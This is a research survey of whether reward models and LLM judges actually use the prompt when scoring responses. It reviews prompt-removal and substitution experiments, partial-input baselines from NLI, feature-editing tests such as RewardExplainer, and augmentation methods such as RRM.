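Mao and colleagues measured the reward gap between paired responses using QRM-Llama3-8B, a published reward model, and response pairs from two of its training datasets. They computed each gap under the original prompt and under prompts drawn at random from the dataset, then plotted the original gaps with the mean and standard deviation of the new ones. The new gaps centred on the original values, and they conclude that the gap depends mainly on the responses.

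How many verdicts stayed the same also depends on how widely the gaps spread around their original values, so it can't be worked out just from knowing that the gaps stay centred there. Suppose the gaps for one pair follow a normal distribution across random prompts, with the original gap as the mean. If the original gap is twice the standard deviation, about 98% of random prompts leave the verdict unchanged, but if it is half the standard deviation, only about 69% do.

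The choice of data also made this result more likely. Training widened the gaps on these pairs, so the model may have learned to recognise some of the responses, as the scorer $s(y)$ in the first section does. On new pairs it would have to rely on something else, which might or might not involve the prompt. The measurement is good evidence that one reward model can keep its preferences on familiar pairs when the prompt is wrong, but weak evidence about reward models in general.

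### How far scores fall under a wrong prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made much broader measurements by rescoring responses from HelpSteer2, a later dataset in the HelpSteer series, with the substitute prompts described earlier. The table shows the average fall in score for their six main models, in standard deviations of the original scores. The paraphrase column instead shows the average size of the change in either direction. The last column shows each model's score on Focus, the section of *RewardBench 2* in which the wrong responses answer slightly different questions.

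| Reward model | Random prompt | Nearest by word overlap | Related task | Paraphrase | Focus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 3.09 | 2.16 | 0.18 | 96% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 3.60 | 3.38 | 2.55 | 0.23 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.08 | 0.14 | 51% |
| ArmoRM | 3.65 | 3.24 | 1.90 | 0.17 | 73% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 3.11 | 2.16 | 0.20 | 97% |
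| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 2.94 | 1.77 | 0.12 | 75% |

All six models lowered a response's score much more when its prompt was replaced with a different request than when the prompt was reworded. Depending on the model, a response scored higher under its own prompt than under all four random prompts 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

A reward model could produce falls like these without comparing the prompt with the response, if it scored every response higher under some prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ruled this out for random prompts by replacing every response with the same stock reply. The original prompt then scored highest only 19% to 21% of the time, which is what guessing would give. So the falls come from $m(x,y)$, the fit between prompt and response, not from the prompt shift $b(x)$. In a statistical model of the scores, the match between a response and its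 own prompt had 4 to 18 times as much effect as the response's identity.

How far scores fall also depends on how much of the response is still relevant to the new prompt. On a subset of the prompts, scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B fell by 2.67 standard deviations when the new question came from a different domain, by 1.15 when it covered only part of the original, and by 1.00 when it was a broader question that included the original. The 1.00 fall is surprisingly large, but it is less than a third of the fall under random prompts.

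Focus scores match the drops under related tasks better than the drops under random prompts. The three models with the largest drops under related tasks all score at least 94% on Focus, while the Tulu model has the smallest drop and the lowest Focus score. ArmoRM has the largest drop under random prompts but scores only 73% on Focus. Detecting that a response is about the wrong subject seems to be a different skill from detecting that it answers the wrong question about the right subject. This pattern still needs to be confirmed, because it comes from only six models, some built on closely related language models.

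LLM judges behaved similarly. On HelpSteer, random prompts lowered the scores by 2.92 standard deviations for Qwen3-8B, 2.24 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 2.06 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

A wrong prompt may lower both scores in a pair by the same amount, so these large falls are compatible with the steady gaps that Mao and colleagues found.

### Averages over a prompt and verdicts within it

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also averaged each model's scores for the four responses to each HelpSteer prompt, averaged the human helpfulness ratings of the same responses, and correlated the two averages across prompts. With the original prompts, the correlation was between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the model. In the generic-prompt condition, where one fixed instruction replaced every prompt, it was between −0.03 and 0.15, so the average scores gave little indication of which prompts had received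 good responses.

It would be easy to take this as proof that the models' verdicts also depend on the prompt, but averages over a prompt and verdicts within it can change independently. In this invented example, human raters gave higher ratings to the responses to prompt 1:

| | Response A | Response B | Average | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, original | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | A |
| Prompt 2, original | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | A |
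| Prompt 1, replaced by generic | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | A |
| Prompt 2, replaced by generic | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | A |

The averages swap places, so their correlation with the ratings goes from 1 to −1, yet verdict agreement is 100%. Conversely, swapping the two scores within each prompt would flip every verdict but leave the averages unchanged.

The original correlation also overstates how well the models judge the prompts themselves, because the scores and ratings cover the same responses. A prompt that happened to receive four good responses gets a high average from both the model and the raters. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged the model's scores over half of the responses and the raters' scores over the other half, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.31. The raters' averages for the two halves correlated at 0.38.

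For two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the only substitution result is a variance share, the fraction of the variation in scores that lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer, replacing the original prompts with a generic one changed the share from 0.60 to 0.61 for Sonnet and from 0.55 to 0.61 for Haiku. These small changes don't show that the replacement had little effect on the judges' scores, because the share can stay nearly the same even when the scores change a lot. For the open model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the share also changed little, from 0.56 to 0.61, but the average score of each prompt's responses under the original prompt correlated at only 0.11 with their average under the generic one. Responses to the same prompt resemble one another, so their scores stay close together under almost any instruction,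 even if the groups of responses that score high change completely.

Better evidence about verdicts comes from a regression in the paper's appendix that compares responses to the same prompt. Its slope shows how much higher a model scores a response that people rated one standard deviation higher, so a positive slope means that the model tends to favour the better-rated response. The slopes for HelpSteer, in standard deviations of the scores, are:

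| Reward model | Original prompt | Generic prompt | Random prompts | Nearest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| ArmoRM | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

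With the generic and nearest prompts, all responses to the same original prompt received the same substitute prompts, so any shift $b(x)$ cancels in the comparison. In the random condition, each response received its own substitutes, so the shifts may not cancel.

Under the generic prompt, one model's preference for better-rated responses nearly disappeared, and two others tended to favour the worse-rated ones. Those two models' slopes changed sign, which could not happen if they ranked responses without using the prompt. The other three models kept between 31% and 44% of their original slopes. Rescaling could explain part of that decline, because the slopes are in units of the overall spread of scores, and the variation between prompts grew for these models. For ArmoRM, the variance shares imply that rescaling alone would have lowered the slope from 0.54 to about 0.35. The measured slope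 was 0.17, so the reward gaps must also have changed.

The results depend on the dataset as much as on the model. On HelpSteer2, the slopes under the generic prompt also fell for all six models but stayed positive, between 0.07 and 0.23. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 differ in where the responses came from, who rated them and how, and the paper does not separate the effects of these differences. Without the original prompt, URM still slightly favoured the better response on HelpSteer2 but favoured the worse one on HelpSteer, so a test on only one dataset would have missed this reversal.

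Prior exposure to HelpSteer ratings may also partly explain the slopes that remained under the generic prompt. ArmoRM and the DPA model both trained on these ratings, and they kept the largest slopes. They may have learned which response features HelpSteer's raters liked, much as QRM-Llama3-8B kept its gaps on its own training data. But exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the Tulu model kept a slope of 0.15 without any documented training on HelpSteer.

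### What LLM judges need to see

In the maths experiments, the solution contained much of the information needed to judge it, but when the task is to check a text against a source, most of that information is outside the text. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested judges with and without the material that an answer was supposed to follow. In one example, a user asked what it usually costs to add a storey to a house, and the system answered that the passages it had retrieved did not allow an estimate. A judge that saw only the answer reported no problems in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

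Three judges were tested on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims labelled by whether a source supports them. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source, where guessing gives 50%. With the source, it was between 77.5% and 79.5%. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, but paying for a better judge did not make up for the missing source.

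Showing the source raised every judge's balanced accuracy by at least 18.8 points, so it must have changed each judge's verdict on at least about 19% of items, if faulty and sound items count equally. The judges were assessing single claims rather than choosing between two responses, but the same logic applies.

The right input to remove depends on the task. In an experiment that varied four of the judge's inputs separately, Kumar and colleagues found that the source accounted for the entire improvement in finding errors, raising the share found by 32 percentage points. A statement of the requirements reduced false complaints the most, and the user's question helped with neither. A tester who removed only the question would see little change in the judge's performance and might wrongly conclude that it ignored the prompt, when it relied heavily on another part.

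The relevance of the material mattered more than its amount. Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full source. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints per sound answer from 12.4 to 20.9, so here too the wrong information itself caused errors.

In the revision experiment described earlier, the language model's first answers met 84% of the constraints. Revising them with feedback from a judge that had not seen the task lowered this to 70%. Revising without feedback instead raised it from 84% to 87%, and revising with an exact list of the failed constraints raised it to 90%. Kumar and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before their experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they could test met the predicted thresholds, so their measurements deserve more trust than the theory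 behind them.

Judges may also agree with one another when their input doesn't determine the grade. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. Every grader received the question, the official grading rules, a reference answer and the candidate's answer. The rules determined the grade for ten of the answers, and the examiners and models largely agreed on those. For the other five, the rules did not specify how to grade an answer that reached the correct conclusion but omitted a decisive statute.

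On those five, two examiners gave high marks and one gave very low marks, and both readings of the rules were defensible. Of the 26 models, 22 graded in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently applied the strict reading. This pattern held across developers, model sizes and prices.

The study is small, and all five disputed answers respond to a single question. But it matters for the sorting procedure described earlier, in which several LLM judges compare two responses without the prompt. If the judges all agree, one response may be better under any prompt, or the judges may share a default preference when the prompt is missing. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found such a default in models from many developers, so using judges from several model families protects against this problem less than it seems to. Adding human judges who also don't see the prompt would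 be a better safeguard.

### The missing agreement rates

Xu and colleagues report accuracies and rank correlations for maths, Mao and colleagues plot gaps for one model, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report drops in score, variance shares and slopes. None of these results is a verdict agreement rate on a general preference benchmark such as RewardBench.

Under the generic prompt, the slope for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on HelpSteer was close to zero, which suggests that the model picked the better-rated response about half the time. If it picks that response 70% of the time with the original prompt, which is plausible for a model of this kind, it could pick the same response with both prompts for at most about 80% of the pairs, and possibly for as few as 20%.

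Modrzejewski and Radzikowski have already scored every response under both its own prompt and a fixed instruction, and they plan to release the scores. Those scores would be enough to calculate the exact verdict agreement of all six main models on two datasets, that is, how often each model prefers the same response in a pair under both prompts, without rerunning any model.

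## What high agreement does and does not show

Suppose a reward model's scores favor the same response on 90% of pairs with and without the prompt. This does not mean that the model ignores the prompt 90% of the time, because its choice can stay the same for at least four reasons.

High agreement may mean that the model relies on shortcuts. If it always prefers the longer response, removing the prompt won't change its choice. Or one response may be better under almost any prompt. A model that uses every prompt would still reject an explanation of Schrödinger's cat that wrongly brings in quantum entanglement. The model may also infer the prompt from the response, as when a maths solution restates the problem. Or it may use the prompt when it has one and fall back on general quality, such as accuracy and clarity, when it doesn't. The response that suits the prompt better is often also the clearer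 one, so both methods often favour the same response.

Only reliance on shortcuts is a fault in the model. The agreement rate doesn't show which explanation is right, but the explanations predict different results in further tests.

| Explanation | Pairs that need the prompt, with it removed | Label-reversing items, with their prompts | Changing a surface feature, with the prompt present |
|---|---|---|---|
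| Shortcuts | Verdict stays | One of two comparisons right | Verdict follows the feature |
| One response better under almost any prompt | No prediction | No prediction | Verdict stays |
| Prompt inferred from the response | Verdict stays if the response reveals the prompt | Both right | Verdict stays |
| Fallback on general quality | Verdict often changes | Both right | Verdict stays |

Agreement may be high because one response in many pairs is better whatever the prompt. That would be a property of the pairs rather than the model, and it gives no reason to expect any particular level of agreement on pairs that need the prompt. A tester can check this explanation by comparing agreement on pairs that judges could settle without the prompt with agreement on the rest. If agreement is 97% on the first group and 60% on the second, pairs with an obvious winner account for much of the overall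 agreement.

Inference and fallback are harder to tell apart because a model of either kind does well when the prompt is present. The tester can have a language model guess the missing prompt from both responses, then have people judge whether the guess matches the original. If the reward model keeps its verdict mainly on pairs where the guess was right, it is probably inferring the prompt too. If its verdicts change about equally often on both kinds of pair, fallback is more likely. A more direct test is to edit the restated request out of the responses and remove the prompt again. Different explanations can hold for different pairs, even with the same model, so the tester should expect a mixture.

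### Removing a question and swapping it

Xu and colleagues found that reward models for maths kept most of the benefit of selection without the question, but most lost nearly all of it when given the wrong question. They conclude that the models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and rely less on understanding the problem than researchers assume.

Swapping the question would not have affected a model that judged only the solution's coherence, so the results rule out this explanation for the two Llama models and probably for the larger Skywork model. The results are less clear for the smaller Skywork model, which kept between a third and a half of its gain with the wrong question. But the whole gain was only about two points, so this could be chance.

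Visible errors probably explain part of the result without the question, since a slip such as 7 × 8 = 54 makes a solution worse whatever the question was. But the slip is just as visible next to the wrong question, so a model that relied only on such errors would have kept its gain there too. A likely reason for the loss is that every solution is wrong for the wrong question. A model that estimates the chance of a correct answer may then score them all near zero, and coincidences, such as a number that appears in both the question and a solution, may decide the ranking. This could happen only if the model compares the solution with the question.

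The experiments don't show whether the models infer the missing question or fall back on general quality. Xu and colleagues also deleted the first half of each solution, which is most likely to restate information from the question, but they left the question in place. Deleting both would be more informative. When the Llama outcome model chose among eight solutions, each deletion alone lowered performance by 3.0 points. If deleting both lowered it by well over 6 points, that would suggest that the model uses the opening steps to replace the missing question, although the drop could also occur because half a solution without a question is a very unusual input.

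In their most drastic edit, the researchers kept the question and deleted all of the solution except the final answer. This changed scores more than any other deletion, which they take as evidence that the models depend on complete reasoning steps instead of understanding the problem. But a model can judge a bare answer only by solving the problem itself, and an unsupported answer may deserve a lower score. The comparison also used raw scores, so part of the change may be common to all solutions.

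The experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion that the models check whether a solution fits its question, which Xu and colleagues also count as consistency. It is less clear whether the models follow the reasoning. A model that only checked whether the numbers in a solution came from the question would also react to swapped questions and altered numbers. That check would be of little help in choosing among several solutions that all copied the numbers correctly, but visible errors might explain the rest of the gain.

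A better test would pair a correct solution with one that applies the wrong operation to the right numbers but makes no arithmetic mistake. If the question asks for the price of 12 pens at $3 each, one solution multiplies and the other divides. Neither contains a visible error, so a model can't reliably choose the right one without the question.

### A case with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a reward model gives the same verdict with and without the prompt on 840 of 1,000 pairs (84% agreement). The tester then sorts the pairs by whether judges needed the prompt.

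| Group | Pairs | Same verdict | Changed verdict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt not needed | 600 | 570 | 30 | 95% |
| Prompt needed | 400 | 270 | 130 | 67.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 840 | 160 | 84% |

A perfect judge would also have kept its verdict on about two thirds of the pairs with unchanged verdicts, so those pairs are not evidence of a fault. Of the 160 changed verdicts, 130 are on pairs where the prompt should matter.

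Even the 270 unchanged verdicts in the second group overstate how often the responses alone decided the outcome, because some would match by luck. Suppose the responses fix the verdict on a share $s$ of these pairs, and on the others the verdict without the prompt matches the original half the time. Then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.675, \qquad s = 0.35$$

By this estimate, the responses alone determine the verdict on 140 pairs. The prompt determines it on the other 260, and on half of those the model happens to make the same choice without the prompt. The estimate is rough, since chance may produce matches on more or less than half of those pairs. But it suggests that the pairs to examine for shortcuts make up about 14% of the whole set, far less than the 84% agreement might imply.

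Other models could reach the same 84% in very different ways. One might keep all 600 verdicts in the first group and 240 of the 400 in the second. Another might keep only 440 in the first group and all 400 in the second. The second model is much worse, because its verdicts change only where the prompt shouldn't matter.

The 130 changed verdicts on pairs that need the prompt don't show that the model uses the prompt correctly either. To check this, the tester has to compare accuracy with and without the prompt, as in the earlier example with 78% agreement.

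Any agreement below 100% shows that the prompt affects the model's ranking, provided the model is deterministic and the changes are not the result of rounding. If the prompt had no effect on the ranking, the reward gap between the two responses would be the same in both conditions. But the effect may come from something other than the request, such as the prompt's length. If long prompts tended to come with long chosen responses in the training data, the model could score the longer response higher after a long prompt and the shorter one higher when the prompt is empty. Removing the prompt would then change many of the rankings, even though the model never used what the prompt asked for.

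### The dispute over partial-input tests

Researchers in natural language inference disagreed about how to interpret such results before anyone applied the tests to reward models. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed that a dataset might be flawed even if a hypothesis-only classifier fails on it. After the experiments of 2018, such a failure had looked like a sign that the dataset was sound.

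Two modified versions of SNLI contain obvious flaws that a classifier can't find if it sees only the hypothesis. In one, each example appears three times with three different labels, and the premise in each copy is replaced with the name of its label. The hypothesis-only classifier sees the same sentence with all three labels, so it can't beat chance, while a model that also sees the premise can read the answer there. In the other version, the premise contains one code word and the hypothesis contains another. The word A in the premise means entailment if the hypothesis contains B, neutral if it contains D and contradiction if it contains F. Other premise words follow different rules, so neither sentence reveals the label on its own.

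Feng and colleagues also found a less artificial example in the original SNLI. Their classifier scored 70.1% with only the hypothesis and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise, which corrected 15% of its errors. With only the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", it wrongly chose entailment. Adding the word "camera" changed its answer to contradiction, which was correct, though a person would not consider that one word enough to decide. The answer apparently changed because people in front of cameras in the training data are usually smiling.

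Word overlap between prompt and response poses the same problem in preference data, and it also makes low agreement harder to interpret. If a reward model relied on overlap, removing the prompt would change many of its preferences, and the low agreement would look like good use of the prompt.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, questioned the opposite inference, that a model given the full input ignores context if a partial-input baseline does well. They apply the fallback explanation to natural language inference by comparing the model to a person who learns a task from examples that contain giveaway clues. The person has to use the clues if the relevant information is hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly when all the information is available.

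Srikanth and Rudinger tested this by choosing examples that a simple classifier had got right from clues, then rewriting the premise by hand so that a different label became correct. In one example, the hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, which made the hypothesis false, and the new one had the ox carrying her through the Sahara. A second researcher labelled the 600 edited examples without seeing the intended answers. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that Srikanth and Rudinger had trained on the original data, was right on 75% to 90% of the examples for most kinds of label change, but on only 42% of the SNLI examples where the label changed from neutral to entailment. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 16% on the edited SNLI examples. RoBERTa had learned to use the premise despite the clues, though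 it still failed on about a quarter of the examples.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found that when part of the input is enough to predict the label well, whether models ignore the rest depends on the dataset. They replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen example, which should almost always make "neutral" the correct label. They then counted how often the prediction changed, using only examples where the model had not already predicted "neutral". On MNLI, an inference dataset with strong clues in the hypotheses, models changed between 47% and 82% of their predictions, so they often kept an answer that no longer had any support. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, a model trained on the questions alone scored 98.5%, yet models trained on the full input changed at least 97% of their predictions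 when the passage was replaced.

These results do not carry over directly to reward models, because a preference comparison has no "neutral" option. If neither response fits a random prompt, a reward model still has to score one of them higher, so an unchanged verdict is not an error. The test would suit an LLM judge that could answer that neither response fits.

Passing the test is also weak evidence of competence. Elazar and colleagues note that a model could score almost perfectly by checking for shared words, since randomly paired sentences seldom share many. They also trained T5-large on examples with swapped premises. The proportion of predictions it changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, but its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%, so it had learned to recognise unrelated sentences without getting better at related ones.

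The models in these experiments are outdated, and their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the arguments about what a partial-input test can prove don't depend on the models' age.

### What language models do without the question

Larger language models made inference a more plausible explanation. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models multiple-choice items without the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was significantly higher than it would have been from always choosing the most common answer position. The highest accuracy was 58.5%, on HellaSwag, which has four choices per item. HellaSwag was also the only one of the three datasets in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped.

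To test whether the models had memorised the items, Balepur and colleagues tried prompts that made the choices useless, for example by making all four identical. Accuracy then stayed close to that of always choosing the most common position, so memorisation did not explain the result. They also asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer their own guess, which worked about as well as choosing directly. For one model on science questions, they examined 43 cases in which the guessed question had led to the right answer and could be answered by one of the choices. The guess matched the meaning of the original question in 42% of these cases. Inferring the question therefore explained part of the models' accuracy, but not all of it.

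Later work does not count every partial-input success as a flaw, because the model may have inferred the missing question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the experiment with models that write out their reasoning before answering. When the question was removed, reasoning improved accuracy only about half the time, but the written reasoning showed models using strategies such as reconstructing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, flags an item only if language models can solve it from the choices alone and the question they infer does not match the original.

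One of its examples shows why the second condition matters. The choices are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink on the list, or it might reach the same answer without a shortcut by inferring that the question is about recycling.

A reward model has less opportunity to infer the prompt than the models in the 2024 experiments did, because it scores each response separately. When those models judged one choice at a time without the question, they generally did worse on the two knowledge datasets than when they saw all four choices. Inferring the prompt from a single response can also mislead, because a response that answers a neighbouring question suggests that question and is a good answer to it. Inference is therefore a poor explanation for high agreement on pairs in which one response answers the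 wrong question. It is more plausible for maths solutions that restate the same problem, and for LLM judges that can compare both responses.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of judges that identify where an AI agent's work went wrong, tests directly whether a judge uses a cue by moving the cue within the same record and leaving the error where it was. It also measures accuracy, since a judge may depend on a cue without following it to its new place. The same approach works for surface features in responses.

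### Finding the features behind the verdict

If agreement stays high on pairs that need the prompt, the tester can look for the features responsible. A regression gives a list of candidates. For each pair, the quantity to explain is the prompt-free gap $g$. The ordinary reward gap would be a worse choice because it also includes the effect of the prompt. With four common features, the regression is

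$$g_i = \beta_L L_i + \beta_F F_i + \beta_R R_i + \beta_T T_i + e_i$$

$L_i$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the two responses' lengths, and $F_i$ is the difference in the number of headings, bullet points and other formatting marks. $R_i$ is 1 if only response 1 is a refusal, −1 if only response 2 is, and 0 otherwise. $T_i$ is the difference in tone, such as warmth, as rated by a language model that isn't given the prompt. The last term, $e_i$, is the part the features don't explain. The equation has no constant because swapping the two responses should reverse the sign of both sides. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the slopes comparable.

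A large slope for length means that the model tends to give longer responses higher scores after controlling for the other three features. It doesn't show that length causes the higher scores. Detailed responses are usually longer, so a reward model that responded only to useful detail would also have a large slope for length.

Suppose the gap depends only on the difference in useful detail, with a slope of 1, and detail and length are both in standard units and have a correlation of 0.7. A regression on length alone then gives a slope of 0.7, although padding a response with empty sentences would not raise its score. Adding a measure of detail to the regression helps, but if that measure is imprecise, the regression will still attribute some of the effect of detail to length.

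Correlation can also miss a feature that matters. Suppose a model scores 100-word responses 1, 300-word responses 3 and 500-word responses 1. The correlation between length and score is zero, even though length completely determines the score. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* criticizes earlier methods for measuring bias with the Pearson coefficient, which captures only linear relationships. Plotting the gap against each feature is an easy way to check for nonlinear ones.

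Whether a refusal is right depends heavily on the prompt, so the weights the tester gave to different prompts when calculating $g$ affect the slope for refusals more than the other slopes. If the set consists mostly of harmful requests, a general preference for refusals may be correct.

### Editing one feature at a time

Changing one feature of a response and keeping the rest the same gives much stronger evidence that a reward model uses that feature than a correlation does. Wu and colleagues noticed that in RewardBench's maths pairs, by accident, the correct solution always gives its final answer in a box and the wrong one always gives it under an "Answer" heading. A response-only baseline could get every pair right from this difference alone. When they swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Since nothing else had changed, the format must have determined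 the model's choice on at least 22% of the pairs. But a model that went by format alone would have fallen below 5%, so this one also used the content.

That test depended on someone noticing the pattern. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for features that nobody had listed in advance. They trained a language model to compare two responses and name specific behaviours that a reward model seems to favour, such as answering directly before giving context. Another language model then added the behaviour to the lower-scored response and removed it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passed if adding the behaviour raised the score and removing it lowered the score. Rewriting might also change scores for unrelated reasons, but if it always moved them in the same direction, the explanation would fail one of the two tests.

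To keep the edits small, the procedure first checks that the behaviour is clear in the higher-scored response and weak or absent in the other. It also picks out the exact words that show the behaviour and starts the edit from them. Two LLM judges rated the edits between 9.2 and 9.6 out of 10 on average. Without this preparation, edits that added the behaviour were almost as good, but edits that removed it scored only 8.0 and 8.4. One judge was the model that had written the edits, though the other gave similar ratings.

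Across three reward models, explanations from the fully trained system predicted which response the reward model preferred 82% to 92% of the time, but only 38% to 48% of them passed both edits. Some failures may be due to poor edits, but many of the named behaviours probably correlated with the model's preference without causing it.

Even a successful edit may change more than one thing. In one example, the user asks why waves are always on land, and the behaviour being edited is an invitation to say which type of wave they mean. Adding the invitation to the lower-scored response raised its score by 2.47, but the edit also replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. Deleting the invitation from the higher-scored response changed nothing else and lowered its score by 0.31, so this is the cleaner estimate of the invitation's effect. It is small compared with the gap of 8.78 between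 the two responses, so the invitation did not determine which one scored higher.

Another example does suggest that one feature decided the preference. The prompt asks for the solution of $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is −1. One response works through numbered steps to the wrong answer of 24, and the other gives only the wrong answer of 4. RM-Mistral-7B, one of the three reward models, scored the first response 2.42 higher. Removing that response's step-by-step explanation lowered its score by 3.59, enough to reverse the preference. The steps contained a mistake, so the model can't have been rewarding correct reasoning. To test what decides a preference, the tester should record whether an edit reverses it as well as whether the score moves in the expected direction.

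He and colleagues also identified six behaviours that might raise a response's score from RM-Mistral-7B without improving the response, including padding, confident wording and restating details from the user's request. In their example of restating, the answer repeats the accuracy figure from the user's question, then gives the same prediction as the plain version. Feng and colleagues warned about this kind of shortcut, which combines prompt and response. A model that relied on it could change its judgement when the prompt was removed, because the response would no longer be restating anything.

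Training the reward model on pairs in which the worse response had one of the six behaviours added raised its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to misleading responses, from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so only about 2.5 points of the improvement can be credited to the added behaviours.

In a prompt-removal test, the tester should test each edit with and without the prompt. If padding the shorter response moves the reward gap by 0.8 in its favour under both conditions, the model has a preference for length that the prompt does not reduce. If padding moves the gap by 0.8 without the prompt but only 0.1 with it, length matters mainly when the model has little other information, as the fallback explanation predicts.

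## Whether the test predicts performance in use

A prompt-removal test would be more useful if its result helped predict how well a reward model performs in use, such as when picking the best of 64 responses. Some evidence comes from training experiments, in which researchers try to make a reward model rely more on the prompt and then compare it with an ordinary one. The rest comes from comparing existing models to see whether those that react more to the prompt also select better responses.

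The test may predict performance in use only loosely. In best-of-N selection, every candidate answers the same prompt, so the reward model rarely has to reject a response to a different question. The maths reward models that Xu and colleagues tested kept much of their benefit even without the question.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

RRM, the training method of Liu and colleagues, includes comparisons that a model can't decide from the responses alone. For each training prompt, it adds the chosen and rejected responses from two other randomly drawn examples, which makes six responses and 15 possible pairs. One of these is the original pair. In eight others, only one response was written for the prompt, and it is labeled the winner even if annotators had rejected it. In the remaining six, neither response was written for the prompt, and the pair is labeled a tie.

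Each response wins four of the mixed comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. A scorer that ignores the prompt therefore gets about half of them right, as it would on a label-reversing set. But a scorer can get almost all of them right by matching topics, so a model trained on them could learn to spot unrelated responses without getting better at judging related ones. Elazar and colleagues saw this happen when they trained an inference model on swapped premises.

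Many of the added examples were too easy to teach the model anything, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set still grew from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%.

They also tested the reward models in use, with Gemma-2-9b-it as the language model. For the DPO rows below, the reward model picked the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. The language model then trained on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no further scoring. Win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval-2, which uses a language model as the judge. The controlled rate adjusts for length.

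| Use | Reward model | Controlled win rate | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.87% | 50.14% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.68% | 53.19% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
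| DPO | RRM without ties | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

These are large gains, but it's unclear how much of them comes from better use of the prompt. ODIN, an earlier method that only separates length from quality, achieved about three quarters of RRM's gain in the controlled win rate. But RRM also raised the uncontrolled win rate, which ODIN lowered. The RRM model also trained on more than three times as many examples as the ordinary one, and the comparison doesn't correct for that.

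The ties train the reward model most directly to use the prompt, because they teach it to have no preference when the prompt fits neither response. A reward model that learned this perfectly would choose almost arbitrarily under random prompts, so its verdict agreement there would be close to 50%. Yet leaving the ties out hardly changed the results. Either the mixed comparisons had already taught the reward model the same thing, or learning it made little difference to the language model.

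Liu and colleagues also tested a response-only shortcut directly. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of about 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, then added it to between 5% and 50% of the candidates in best-of-N selection. The RRM model picked candidates with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, so the augmentation weakened at least one preference unrelated to the prompt.

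### Favouring pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues change which pairs the model learns from without altering the training data. At each step, their algorithm computes the prompt-free gap (chosen minus rejected) for each pair in a batch and divides the pairs into two clusters by this gap. It updates the model only on pairs whose gap is below a moving average of the boundary between the clusters. The other pairs return to the pool and can be drawn again a limited number of times.

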